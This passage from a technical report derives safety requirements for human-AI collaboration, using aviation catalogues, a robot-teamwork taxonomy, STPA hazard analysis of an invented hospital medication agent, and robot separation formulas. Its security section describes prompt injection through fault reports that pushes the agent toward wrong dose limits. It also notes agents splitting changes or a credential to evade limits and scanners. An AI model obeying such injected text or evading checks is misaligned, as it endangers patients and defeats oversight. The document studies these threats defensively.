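Issue 03 of the concept paper is also only a proposal, which EASA planned to consolidate after comments closed on 12 August 2026. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules). The rulemaking task builds on Issue 02, which stops at Level 2. Designers of a Level 3 drone fleet would therefore have to work mainly from the proposed guidance, while a cockpit assistant such as COMBI falls within the draft rules.

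### A catalogue of questions for design teams

The EUROCONTROL paper *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the source of the COMBI, FOCUS and ISA examples, is mainly a catalogue of requirements. The stated total is 165, of which 51 also appear in EASA's guidance, but the numbers below, taken from the paper's list of subcategories, add up to 167. The examples are shortened.

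| Area | Requirements | Example or subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do users take part in identifying hazards? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | If the AI hands over control unexpectedly, does the person have enough information to take it safely? |
| Sense-making | 44 | Can the person see the data that the AI ignored as well as the data it used? |
| Communication | 21 | Do people know whether the AI is monitoring their speech, gestures or heart rate? |
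| Teamworking | 11 | Are there enough skilled people to stabilise the situation if the AI fails? |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Can the person check the system's true state on displays that the AI does not filter? |
| Competencies and training | 18 | new skills and training needs |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | staffing, user acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

The areas come from seven decades of human factors research, existing aviation requirements and the AI Act, though the choice of research was admittedly somewhat subjective. The question about ignored data, for example, comes partly from Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation". Each requirement is a question, such as "In the case of AI control, can the human reject a task?" The design team answers "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", and writes a justification. Teams can begin with the questions about roles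 early in the design and leave those about training and staffing until the system is nearly ready.

Between December 2023 and January 2025, the teams behind the three prototypes worked through the catalogue, each typically taking a full day. The review of FOCUS, which redirects a startled pilot's attention, raised 27 issues for design changes or further tests. The refinements included a clearer display of whether the assistance was on, measurements of workload, and a check on whether its highlighting could interfere with other alarms. The team also added a voice that calls out the instrument to look at, after a simulation in which the colour red had seemed too strong. The COMBI review mainly refined roles and sense-making, and the ISA review mainly refined interaction with controllers and error handling. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* gives no count of issues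 for COMBI or ISA.

The trials show that design teams can use the catalogue and that it prompts changes, but not that it makes a system safer. The catalogue and the prototypes came from the same project, and most of the evidence that the catalogue is useful is the teams' own opinion. No team tried an older checklist for comparison, so some of the 27 issues might have come up anyway. The teams could not yet answer many questions in the last two areas because the designs were too immature. Those areas make up about a quarter of the catalogue and include everything on training and staffing.

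Some answers also show why a question is not yet a requirement. One question is whether users trust the AI without over-trusting it and have learned to recognise its malfunctions. The recorded answer is yes, but according to the justification, nobody had taught the pilots and controllers to recognise malfunctions, and they avoided over-trust because they knew they were using prototypes. The answer to the second part should therefore have been no, and the reason given for the first part will no longer apply once the product is in service.

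A writer should split such entries and turn each part into a testable requirement. For the hospital, the question about unfiltered displays could become "The approval tool shall read the old value directly from the live database, not from the agent's message." To check this, a tester makes the agent report a false old value and confirms that the engineer still sees the true one.

The catalogue leaves out large language models because the paper interprets EU law as excluding them from safety-critical systems. The AI Act contains no such general ban, and the Omnibus even lists generative AI and agentic AI among the technologies that outside bodies may apply to assess in high-risk systems. The hospital can still use most of the questions, although they were not written for an agent like its own. Security was also outside the project's scope. The published question closest to a security requirement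 is "Is the AI robust against edge and corner cases, data bias, and data poisoning?", which combines one attack, data poisoning, with three sources of ordinary error.

### A taxonomy of requirements that already exist

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects and sorts existing requirements rather than writing new ones. The team, from NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, started with 72 candidate sources and kept 14, including robot safety standards, American aviation rules and a NASA standard for spaceflight. Two researchers extracted the requirements separately and agreed on 87% before discussing the rest. They kept a requirement only if it supported coordinated roles, shared responsibility or shared decisions.

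The team derived six categories and 21 subcategories from this construction set of 361 requirements. Fourteen subcategories have a counterpart in the NASA standard and seven are new. The team then collected a validation set of 448 requirements from 19 other sources in six domains, from aerospace to social robots. They placed 412 (92%) in an existing subcategory. The other 36 fitted a category but none of its subcategories. For example, six concerned monitoring the robot's performance, but the taxonomy has a subcategory only for monitoring the person's.

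| Category | Construction set | Validation set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information sharing and awareness | 56 (16%) | 70 (16%) |
| Control and coordination | 59 (16%) | 62 (14%) |
| Communication and decision support | 100 (28%) | 131 (29%) |
| Safety and risk mitigation | 61 (17%) | 60 (13%) |
| Team performance monitoring | 9 (2%) | 21 (5%) |
| Team capabilities and authority | 76 (21%) | 104 (23%) |

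The team also marked each subcategory as led by the human, led by the robot or shared. In a failure, the robot typically detects the fault, the person chooses the response, and both carry it out. Requirements that cover only detection therefore leave out how the response is chosen and carried out.

### Is there a gap around failure?

Four subcategories concern what happens when normal operation ends or the AI reaches its limits. In the validation set they are almost empty.

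| Subcategory | Construction set | Validation set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure recovery | 11 | 1 |
| System initiation, including restart after a stop | 4 | 3 |
| Override and shut-down | 11 | 4 |
| Limits of a decision aid | 3 | 0 |
| Together | 29 of 361 (8.0%) | 8 of 448 (1.8%) |

Mavridou and colleagues conclude that this is "a genuine specification gap", because these subcategories are sparse across different sources. They also argue that the pattern reflects the field and not their choice of sources, because the two sets are so similar.

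The two sets resemble each other across the six categories, but the claimed gap concerns subcategories, where they differ considerably. Decision support falls from 49 requirements in the construction set to 22 in the validation set, while interface design rises from 25 to 64. Safe workspaces and other environmental factors rise from 11 to 40, and 39 of those 40 come from manufacturing. Counts at this level evidently depend on which documents the team included. The four sparse subcategories also differ, with 8 requirements in the validation set instead of the 36 expected at the construction set's rate.

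The kind of source may explain much of the drop. Much of the construction set came from standards and regulations, while the validation set came largely from research papers, many of them from a single conference on human-robot interaction. A researcher who describes a new robot interface has little reason to repeat that the robot needs an emergency stop if a standard already requires one. The team also chose its 19 sources for variety and not as a representative sample. The sources supplied an average of about 24 requirements each, so one more standard with a chapter on stopping and restarting could have doubled the total of 8.

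The count also depends on the sorting rules. The team excluded 375 of 823 candidate statements, some because they described a robot acting alone, and the excluded statements could easily include requirements for recovering from a fault. Including two neighbouring subcategories that also deal with failure, on safe modes and on staying in a safe state, raises the share to 5% in the validation set, against 16% in the construction set. One good requirement may be enough for an emergency stop where a display needs twenty, so a low count does not prove neglect.

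Some of the finding survives these objections. Only 3 of the 361 requirements in the construction set call for a decision aid to declare its own limits, although that set includes the standards where one would expect such requirements. The paper acknowledges that it used English-language sources and Western standards and may have missed relevant literature. The evidence shows that a writer who gathers requirements from published design research will find very few for failure and restart, but it is too thin to show that working systems lack them.

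Security is missing from the six categories for a different reason. The team's search terms included "safety" but not "security", and it selected sources for their operational, safety or teamwork content. The taxonomy therefore doesn't indicate how many security requirements exist. As with the EUROCONTROL catalogue, a specification could cover every category and still have no defence against an attacker.

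### Using a catalogue as a coverage check

Mavridou and colleagues suggest placing each requirement of a draft specification in the taxonomy and looking for empty subcategories. The hospital can do this with the requirements it has so far. Approval of the exact change belongs under responsibility delineation, and showing the old and new values belongs under decision support. Leaving the record unchanged when nobody answers counts as staying in a safe state, and refusing changes while the reference list is offline counts as a safe mode. The rule that sends every tenth fault to the engineer fits best under human operational constraints, which covers requirements about the person.

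Nothing in the draft falls under the four sparse subcategories. This shows what the check can add, though it isn't further evidence of a gap, because the hospital is an invented case. When the agent stopped halfway through a batch, the engineer who had to work out which records were wrong lacked a requirement from one of these subcategories.

| Empty subcategory | Possible requirement for the hospital |
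| --- | --- |
| Failure recovery | After any interruption, the approval tool shall mark each approved change as written, not written or unknown. |
| System initiation | After an emergency stop, the agent shall write nothing until the on-call engineer restarts it. |
| Override and shut-down | One command from the engineer shall end the agent's write access within five seconds, even if the agent does not respond. |
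| Limits of a decision aid | If the agent cannot match a medicine to the reference list, it shall draft no correction and shall pass the report to a pharmacist. |

The five seconds are invented, like the earlier waiting time. The restart rule adapts a rule for robots in the construction set, under which a robot stopped by a failure resumes only after a deliberate restart from outside the shared workspace.

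Some subcategories will stay empty for good reasons. The hospital's agent has no physical workspace, so the writer can mark environmental factors as not applicable and note why. A filled subcategory doesn't guarantee a good requirement, since "the operator shall oversee the AI" would also count as an entry. The check only finds missing topics, so the writer still has to judge each requirement by the usual quality attributes.

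It also helps to borrow requirements from other fields. Healthcare supplied about 75 requirements to the validation set, from three sources. Of these, 32 concern communication and decision support, and only one concerns safety and risk mitigation. (The figure of 75 comes from adding up the categories, because the paper's domain totals add up to 482 instead of 448.) A hospital that looked only at healthcare robots would learn a lot about presenting information but almost nothing about stopping safely, which the robot and aviation standards cover.

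The writer should then repeat the check in the other direction, from the list of losses to the catalogues. The EUROCONTROL areas on staffing, wellbeing and competencies cover exhausted engineers (C8) and lost skills (C7). Neither catalogue has a separate area for the leak of patient details (C2) or the takeover of the agent's access (C6). The draft rule that the agent cannot edit the pharmacists' reference list also fits none of the 21 subcategories. Article 15 of the AI Act addresses attackers, but in terms too general to test, so the hospital will have to derive these requirements from its own system.

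## Deriving requirements from hazards and threats

The hospital can derive the requirements that the catalogues lack by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed. Older methods identify component failures that could start an accident. The *STPA Handbook* also covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, even when no component has failed. This suits human-AI collaboration systems, because a patient can receive the wrong dose even when the model's draft and the person's approval were each sensible.

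### The steps of STPA

Published versions of STPA have three, four or five steps, depending on how they group the work:

1. List the losses, which are the adverse consequences to prevent, and the hazards that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what controls what, through which commands, and with what feedback.
3. For each command, or control action, find the contexts in which it is unsafe.
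4. Work out the scenarios that could produce each unsafe control action.
5. Write constraints that rule these scenarios out.

The controllers in step 2 may be people, teams, computer programs or agents built on language models, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). The engineer and the agent therefore appear in the same diagram, and the analyst examines their actions the same way.

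Step 3 is based on the idea that a control action is unsafe only in certain contexts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists four ways a control action can lead to a hazard: it is not given; it is given when it should not be; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Steps 3 and 4 produce requirements at different levels of detail. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* use the example of a chemical reactor that is in a hazardous state if it contains catalyst while no water flows through its condenser. Leaving the water valve shut while the reactor contains catalyst is an unsafe control action, which gives the high-level requirement that the reactor must not contain catalyst unless water is flowing. A detailed requirement comes from a scenario, such as the valve sticking shut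 while its sensor indicates that it is open.

*RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case method. The analyst looks for what could happen and does not estimate how often.

### Working through the medication database

The losses come from the hospital's list, and three hazards cover the most serious of them:

- H1: the live database holds a dose limit, unit or warning that pharmacists would reject. This can lead to a patient's death or injury (C1, C3).
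- H2: live records are missing or altered, and engineers cannot restore them quickly (C5, C3).
- H3: patient details are somewhere an outsider can read them (C2).

The control structure is small.

| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacists | set the maximum dose | reference list, and through it the database | queries from the wards |
| On-call engineer | approve | agent | the draft, its explanation, the live record in the approval tool |
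| Agent | execute change | live database | record contents, confirmation of each write |

The diagram shows nurses' fault reports as information that the agent receives, because they are not commands. The analyst then checks "approve" and "execute change" against each of the four ways a command can be unsafe.

| | Execute change (agent) | Approve (engineer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | The agent never writes an approved correction, and everyone believes the fault is gone. | The engineer is asleep, and a wrong dose limit stays live all night. |
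| Wrong | The agent changes records that the engineer did not look at. | The engineer approves a tenfold dose limit. |
| Mistimed | The agent writes a new unit before the number that goes with it. | The engineer approves before checking the affected records, or after someone else has edited one. |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops halfway, so some strengths of a medicine have the new unit and others the old one. | The approval stays valid after the change it was meant for. |

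The duration of an approval matters because the permission lasts after the click that grants it, and an agent could use an old permission for new records.

For step 4, suppose a nurse reports a missing unit on a children's paracetamol suspension. The agent finds that a faulty import left the unit blank, and it drafts a correction that enters "mg" wherever the unit is blank. The condition matches 640 records. Most of these medicines come in milligrams, but levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, comes in micrograms, so the correction would make its dose limit a thousand times too high. The approval tool lists all 640 medicines in a scrolling window. The first twelve are correct. The engineer approves the correction, and the agent applies it exactly as approved.

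This sequence breaks none of the hospital's draft requirements about approval. The engineer approved that exact change, and the tool showed the old value, the new value and the medicines affected. The pharmacists' reference list does not help either if the database compares the numbers but ignores the units. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) mentions such cases, in which a loss occurs even though every component in the control loop works properly.

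The *STPA Handbook* divides scenarios into two classes. In the first, the controller issues an unsafe action. The engineer did so after misjudging the extent of the change, because the report and the explanation were about one medicine. In the second, the action is right but the system does not carry it out properly. For example, the faulty import might run again between the approval and the write, so the condition now matches 700 records.

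### From a constraint to a testable requirement

The first constraint from this analysis is that the engineer must not approve a change without knowing which records it affects. No tester can check what the engineer knows, so the writer needs something observable: no change to more than 50 records until the engineer has seen which records are affected and a rollback has been tested. This is better, but it does not specify what blocks the change, what counts as "seen" or whether several small changes add up. A stricter version could read:

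> A change is *checked* once the approval tool has recorded that the on-call engineer displayed every affected record and that a rollback on a current copy of the database restored all of them. The live database shall reject any unchecked change that would bring the total number of records altered by unchecked changes in the past 24 hours above 50. The live database shall count the affected records when it writes, and shall write nothing if they are not the records the engineer approved.

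The database enforces the limit because written instructions did not stop Replit's agent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for something independent of the agent to check each tool call before it runs. The limit covers the total over 24 hours so that the agent cannot evade it by splitting a change to 640 records into thirteen smaller ones, the way OpenAI's model split a credential to get it past a scanner.

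A tester can submit changes to 50 and 51 records, send the 640 records in thirteen parts, add a matching record after the approval, and supply a copy on which the rollback fails. Each case has one correct result. The figure of 50 is invented, and the hospital could choose its own by looking up how many records its past corrections altered and timing how long an engineer takes to check them.

The requirement limits how far a mistake spreads, but a single wrong dose limit can kill a patient. The hospital still depends on the reference list to catch that error, and this check now needs its own requirement: the database shall convert both doses to the same unit before comparing them. A rollback restores the records but does not help a patient who has already received the wrong dose.

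The table also shows a problem with the rule that the agent leaves a record unchanged when nobody answers. The rule is safe when the agent's draft is wrong, but when the live record is wrong, it leaves the error in use. One solution is to flag the record without changing its value. Within one minute of a report about a dose limit, the prescribing screens shall mark that limit as disputed and keep the mark until a pharmacist clears it.

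### The same structure with an attacker

STPA-Sec, the security variant of STPA, links weaknesses that an attacker could use to the same hazardous states that STPA examines. *SAMD* (2026), on medical devices that use AI, lists the steps of STPA-Sec as losses, hazards, control actions, unsafe circumstances and constraints. STPA-Sec differs from STPA mainly in the causes it covers, because the analyst looks for someone who wants the unsafe action to happen.

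Suppose an attacker with a stolen ward login can file fault reports and use them to attempt prompt injection. The hospital can fill in the same eight cells for this threat.

| | Execute change (agent) | Approve (engineer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | The text persuades the agent to close a genuine report as a duplicate. | Two hundred false reports bury the urgent draft. |
| Wrong | The text adds a higher dose limit to a valid correction. | The agent's explanation repeats the attacker's claim that a pharmacist has agreed. |
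| Mistimed | The text tells the agent to delay a correction until the morning round is over. | The attacker files at 4 a.m., when the engineer is least alert. |
| Wrong duration | The text extends the correction to "all related medicines". | The attacker finds a use for an approval that is still valid. |

The first analysis treated fault reports only as information. Here their text works as a command, so the diagram needs another arrow to the agent from anyone who can file a report. From this arrow follows the requirement that the reporter shall select the affected medicine from a list, and the database shall reject any resulting change to another medicine. This requirement does not depend on recognising malicious text, but a general correction, such as the one for blank units, would need a separate route that a pharmacist opens. The attacker could also misuse the "disputed" mark to cover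 the screens with false warnings, so the hospital needs to limit the number of marks per account.

Leaks are harder to find this way because patient details can escape without any unsafe command to the database. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* therefore builds the analysis around the movement of data. Doshi and colleagues take a similar approach to agents. In their example, which involves no attacker, a calendar agent moves a meeting because it clashes with the user's appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

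To find such losses, Doshi and colleagues list the people whom the agent affects, write down what each of them values, and invert it. Privacy becomes a leak, for example. They turn the resulting requirements into rules about data and the order of tool calls, in four tiers. For the hospital, these might be:

- Block: nothing from a fault report goes to a recipient outside the hospital.
- Require: after every write, the agent reads the record back and compares it with the approved draft.
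- Allow: the agent reads medicine records without asking.
- Confirm: a pharmacist agrees before the agent consults a supplier about a fault, in a message without text from the report.

Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for checking logical models. Without rules, the checker quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules it found none, and harmless sequences remained possible. The result covers sequences up to a fixed length and assumes every piece of data has the right label. If the hospital's form labels free text as impersonal, the block lets a patient's name through. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce such rules in a real agent.

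### Risk modelling for collaborative AI

STPA gives the hospital a list of unsafe actions but not the conditions that make them likely. A group from Italy and Austria works on those conditions for robots. Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, describe an arm that sorts objects from a conveyor belt and learns the sorting from an operator's demonstrations. Their risk model connects five kinds of element:

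- a situation, such as close interaction between the operator and the arm
- indicators of the situation, such as both being in the shared space
- domain features, which are measurable conditions that affect what the AI perceives, such as the light or the speed of the person's movements (0 to 2 metres per second)
- a risk event, such as a distance below a threshold
- the goal that the event threatens, such as no contact

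A program then simulates the situation many times. Trying every combination of features would take too long, so a search algorithm looks for those that bring the person and the arm closer together. *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) reports a violation that appeared when the belt sped up from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. The arm moved faster, so it needed a larger protective zone, and the operator's left hand was inside that zone, partly hidden from the camera.

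The software builds a decision tree from the labelled runs, and an engineer can read its branches as rules. In one example, an illuminance below 100 very probably leads to a violation. This rule translates almost directly into the requirement that the arm shall not work beside a person in less light than this. STPA could identify "the controller does not slow the arm when a hand is near" as unsafe, but it would not supply the illuminance threshold.

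The search can only find what the modeller includes. Elsewhere in the article, Adigun and colleagues give 100 to 10,000 lux as a possible illuminance range, and a search within that range would not have produced the rule. The results also come from a simulated operator in a laboratory demonstration, and the published risk models contain no attacker.

For the hospital, the domain features might be the hour, the number of affected records, the number of drafts so far that night and the similarity of the medicines' names. A simulator can reproduce the database, but it would also have to model an engineer who reads well at 9 p.m. but badly by 4 a.m. Adigun and colleagues write that existing techniques do not fully address the variability and uncertainty of human behaviour.

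### What to assume about the person

Any requirement that relies on an approval contains an assumption about the person who gives it. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, make that assumption explicit. They treat the interaction as a game in which the AI tries to avoid failure and an imaginary adversary chooses the person's actions. Let z be the AI's internal picture of the interaction, F the set of pictures in which the AI judges that a failure may have occurred, and A(z) the set of actions that the person is permitted to take in z. "Permitted" here means that the designer has to reckon with the action, not that anyone approves of it. The safe set is then:

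Ω = { z₀ : some AI policy keeps z out of F at every later time, for every human behaviour within A(z) }

A policy is a rule that selects the AI's next action from z. The order of the conditions matters, because the AI has to commit to one policy that works against everything the person might do. The same idea can be expressed as a number. If ℓ(z) measures how far the system is from failure, and is negative inside F, then

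V(z₀) = max over AI policies of the min over permitted human behaviours of the min over time of ℓ(z)

and the starting state is safe if V(z₀) is at least zero. The definition looks ahead because harm may follow later from an action that looks harmless now. In one of Bajcsy and Fisac's examples, a chatbot tells a child to put food in a bowl. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the child may pick a metal bowl and put it in the microwave, so the safe advice is to ask for a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

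The result depends on A(z). At one extreme, the hospital makes the most pessimistic assumption, that the engineer may approve anything or never answer. If the live record is correct, the agent can then stay safe only by withholding every draft that the automatic checks might fail to stop, which rules out most useful work on doses. If the live record is already wrong and only the engineer can release a correction, no policy avoids failure, so the state is outside Ω from the start. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that pessimistic assumptions often make automation too cautious even in ordinary use.

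At the other extreme, the hospital assumes a typical engineer who reads every draft and rejects the wrong ones. It therefore treats every draft as safe, even the two hundredth of the night, and its analysis omits the accident in which a tired engineer approves a wrong draft.

A third option is to give the person an error probability. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) uses a method from the chemical industry that multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each layer of protection fails. If the agent sends 20 drafts a night and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose that no automatic check stops, there are 7.3 such drafts a year. The two middle probabilities below are typical values from Wen.

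| Assumption about the engineer | Probability of approving a dangerous draft | Dangerous approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | 1 | 7.3 a year |
| As reliable as an operator responding to an alarm | 0.1 | one in about 16 months |
| Trained and not under stress | 0.01 | one in about 14 years |
| Reads everything and errs never | 0 | none |

Changing only the assumption about the engineer moves the result from several a year to none. The middle rows also deserve little confidence, because their values come from process plants, not from people reviewing an AI's drafts, and multiplying them is valid only if the layers fail independently. The engineer reads an explanation from the same agent that made the mistake, so a persuasive error is likely to get past both.

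Bajcsy and Fisac's framework allows a compromise, because A(z) can change with the state. The hospital might assume that an engineer rejects a wrong dose when the tool highlights it in a single record. It might also assume that the engineer may approve anything after ten drafts in a shift or when a change affects more than 50 records. The agent could then send the engineer ten drafts per shift but would have to hold the eleventh for somebody else. The 50-record rule already relies on such an assumption. The hospital should list that assumption in the specification under its own number, so that someone can test it by planting errors and knows which requirements to revise if it is false.

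Security needs a different A(z). An attacker may be using the engineer's account, and for that case the hospital should assume the worst.

Bajcsy and Fisac propose a three-part filter to enforce safety while the system runs. A fallback policy is designed only to avoid failure. A monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the AI's next action, and an intervention scheme replaces that action if the fallback would not work. The hospital's fallback could be to draft nothing and mark the limit as disputed. They state as a theorem that a system that starts safe stays out of F whatever the underlying model proposes, provided that the monitor is accurate and the person stays within A(z).

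The guarantee concerns F, the AI's own judgement of failure, and the hospital's agent cannot see what happens on the wards. Bajcsy and Fisac also expect filters with learned parts to offer only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future, so rare disasters would remain possible. When they wrote, these filters existed only for physical systems such as robots. Their evidence that language models can recognise everyday hazards was a few exchanges with GPT-4.

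### How complete and repeatable the analysis is

An analyst who leaves a control action out of the diagram also omits all four of its cells. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that the control structure varies with the analyst's perspective and strongly affects the outcome of the analysis. It defines repeatability as whether different analysts reach the same results on the same system, but does not measure it.

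*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, which goes through the ways each component can fail, and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident. Mean recall, the share of the expected results that participants found, was 0.443 for STPA, 0.326 for failure mode analysis and 0.231 for fault trees, so even STPA users missed more than half on average. The participants took 116 minutes with STPA, 94 with failure mode analysis and 88 with fault trees.

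Nobody can give a general figure for AI systems, because there is no agreed set of correct answers. According to *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), the literature contains no structured dataset of STPA results. The paper uses language models to automate parts of STPA and reports a recall of about 92% across models. Precision, the share of answers that are correct, fell as the number of extraction queries increased. But the prompts asked for items that a specification mentions, such as all the sensors, so a hazard the specification leaves out does not count as a miss.

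In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had five language models run STPA on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. Their software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and way the action can be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The average number of unsafe control actions per system still ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that each model draws the control structure itself, which determines the number of slots.

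When Tetteh and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds, the number of unsafe control actions from a given model usually varied by 12% or less. But runs with similar counts can still differ in their findings. In a further experiment, the software analysed itself under five sets of instructions, three times each. The fullest set gave the steadiest count, with a variation of 2.4%, but the lowest agreement between runs on which safety principles appeared (0.54, where 1 is perfect). This experiment was limited by the very small number of runs and by the software's use of keyword matching to detect the principles.

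Judging the risk is harder for language models than describing it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, gave nine models 3,000 cases that car-safety engineers had analysed, with 1,000 reserved for testing. All the cases concern one malfunction, unintended drive force. Car-safety engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it, and a fixed table converts these ratings into a risk class. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for the risk class, on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally. The best score for controllability, the rating that depends on what a person can do, was 0.216.

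When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models put 41.0% of the risky cases in the class needing no special safety measures, up from 14.9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating them. Even this conclusion seems to overrate the models' ability to explore hazards, because none scored above 0.200 out of 1 for the causal logic of its hazardous events. The models' high scores were mainly for naming the people at risk.

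Language models have performed better on narrower tasks. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy when models complete analyses that engineers and researchers had built. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also found models effective at working through a checklist of unsafe control actions. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), ChatGPT's analysis was comprehensive only when experts reviewed and reorganised every step, which was also the slowest way of working.

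The hospital could therefore let a model propose entries for the cells, while people draw the control structure and decide what to assume about the engineer. Two analysts should draw the structure separately, because any arrow that only one of them draws points to a possible gap. The analysts also need a way to review the scenarios in step 4, where new practitioners may get stuck. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, meant to make gaps visible. The hospital will have less help from software for the table with the attacker. *SAMD*, which presents a tool for finding false-data attacks on medical devices, reports that none of the existing tools for automating STPA covered causes that an attacker initiates.

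## Setting distance, speed and force limits for robots near people

Someone writing requirements for the robot arm that holds a car door can start from published formulas and tables, whereas the hospital's writer had to invent figures such as 50 records and 15 minutes. Most of these formulas and tables are in ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people. According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates most of the specification's requirements. Few other human-AI collaboration systems have requirements this exact. However, the figures are only as reliable as the measurements they are based on, and a learned component makes some of those measurements hard to trust.

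### Ways to share a workspace

In hand guiding, the worker leads the robot's arm by hand. The worker at the car door could use this method to bring the door up to the hinges.

Speed and separation monitoring allows a robot to move while people are around, as long as it can stop before anyone reaches it. Factories usually do this with a light curtain around the robot, which stops the robot when someone crosses the curtain, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). If sensors track the person continuously, the robot can resume as soon as the person steps back. Some research systems keep operating when a person is only about 0.2 metres away.

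Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person but restricts how hard. A worker fastening hinges cannot stay a metre from the door, so this task needs either force limiting or an arm that holds still while the worker is in the shared space. ISO/TS 15066 also lists the second option, known as a monitored stop.

A factory can combine these methods. The arm might move quickly while the worker is far away, then slow down enough as she approaches that a collision would stay within the contact limits.

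### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 as a sum of six terms:

Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

- Sₕ is how far the person travels before the robot has stopped.
- Sᵣ is how far the robot travels before it reacts.
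- Sₛ is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C is how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Zₕ and Zᵣ are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives the same sum and shows how it simplifies at constant speed. If the person moves at vₕ, and the robot moves at vᵣ and takes Tᵣ to react and Tₛ to stop, then Sₕ = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) and Sᵣ = vᵣTᵣ. The person's speed is multiplied by both times because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes.

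Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The last three terms total 0.2 metres. The right-hand column shows the same case with a learned vision component that adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time.

| Term | Without the vision component | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
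| Person's travel | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| Stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.09 m | 1.61 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the required distance, because both the person and the robot keep moving. A factory that has only 1.09 metres available can instead use the formula to calculate the highest safe speed from the distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. With the same brakes and the slower vision component, the arm could move at only about 0.48 m/s.

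The inputs to the distance calculation must be consistent with each other. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes a robot with a top speed of 5 m/s that reacts in 4 milliseconds and takes 100 milliseconds and 50 millimetres to stop. These values give a distance of 0.236 metres before sensor allowances. But a robot that brakes at a constant rate from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres, which would raise the total to about 0.44 metres. A requirement should therefore specify that the stopping time and stopping distance come from the same test, at the same speed and load.

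The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is a default for systems that do not measure how fast the person moves. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) use 2.0 m/s for distances below half a metre. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue that assuming a constant speed makes robots stop needlessly. They use the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will come while the robot brakes. The better of their two methods cut the mean deviation from the planned path by 63% relative to the other method, not to existing industrial equipment.

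The formula gives the minimum distance. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) notes that integrators, the companies that build a robot into a production line, must increase it to suit their sensors and risk analysis.

### Limits on contact

For power and force limiting, ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that cannot move away, from transient contact, in which it strikes a body part that can recoil.

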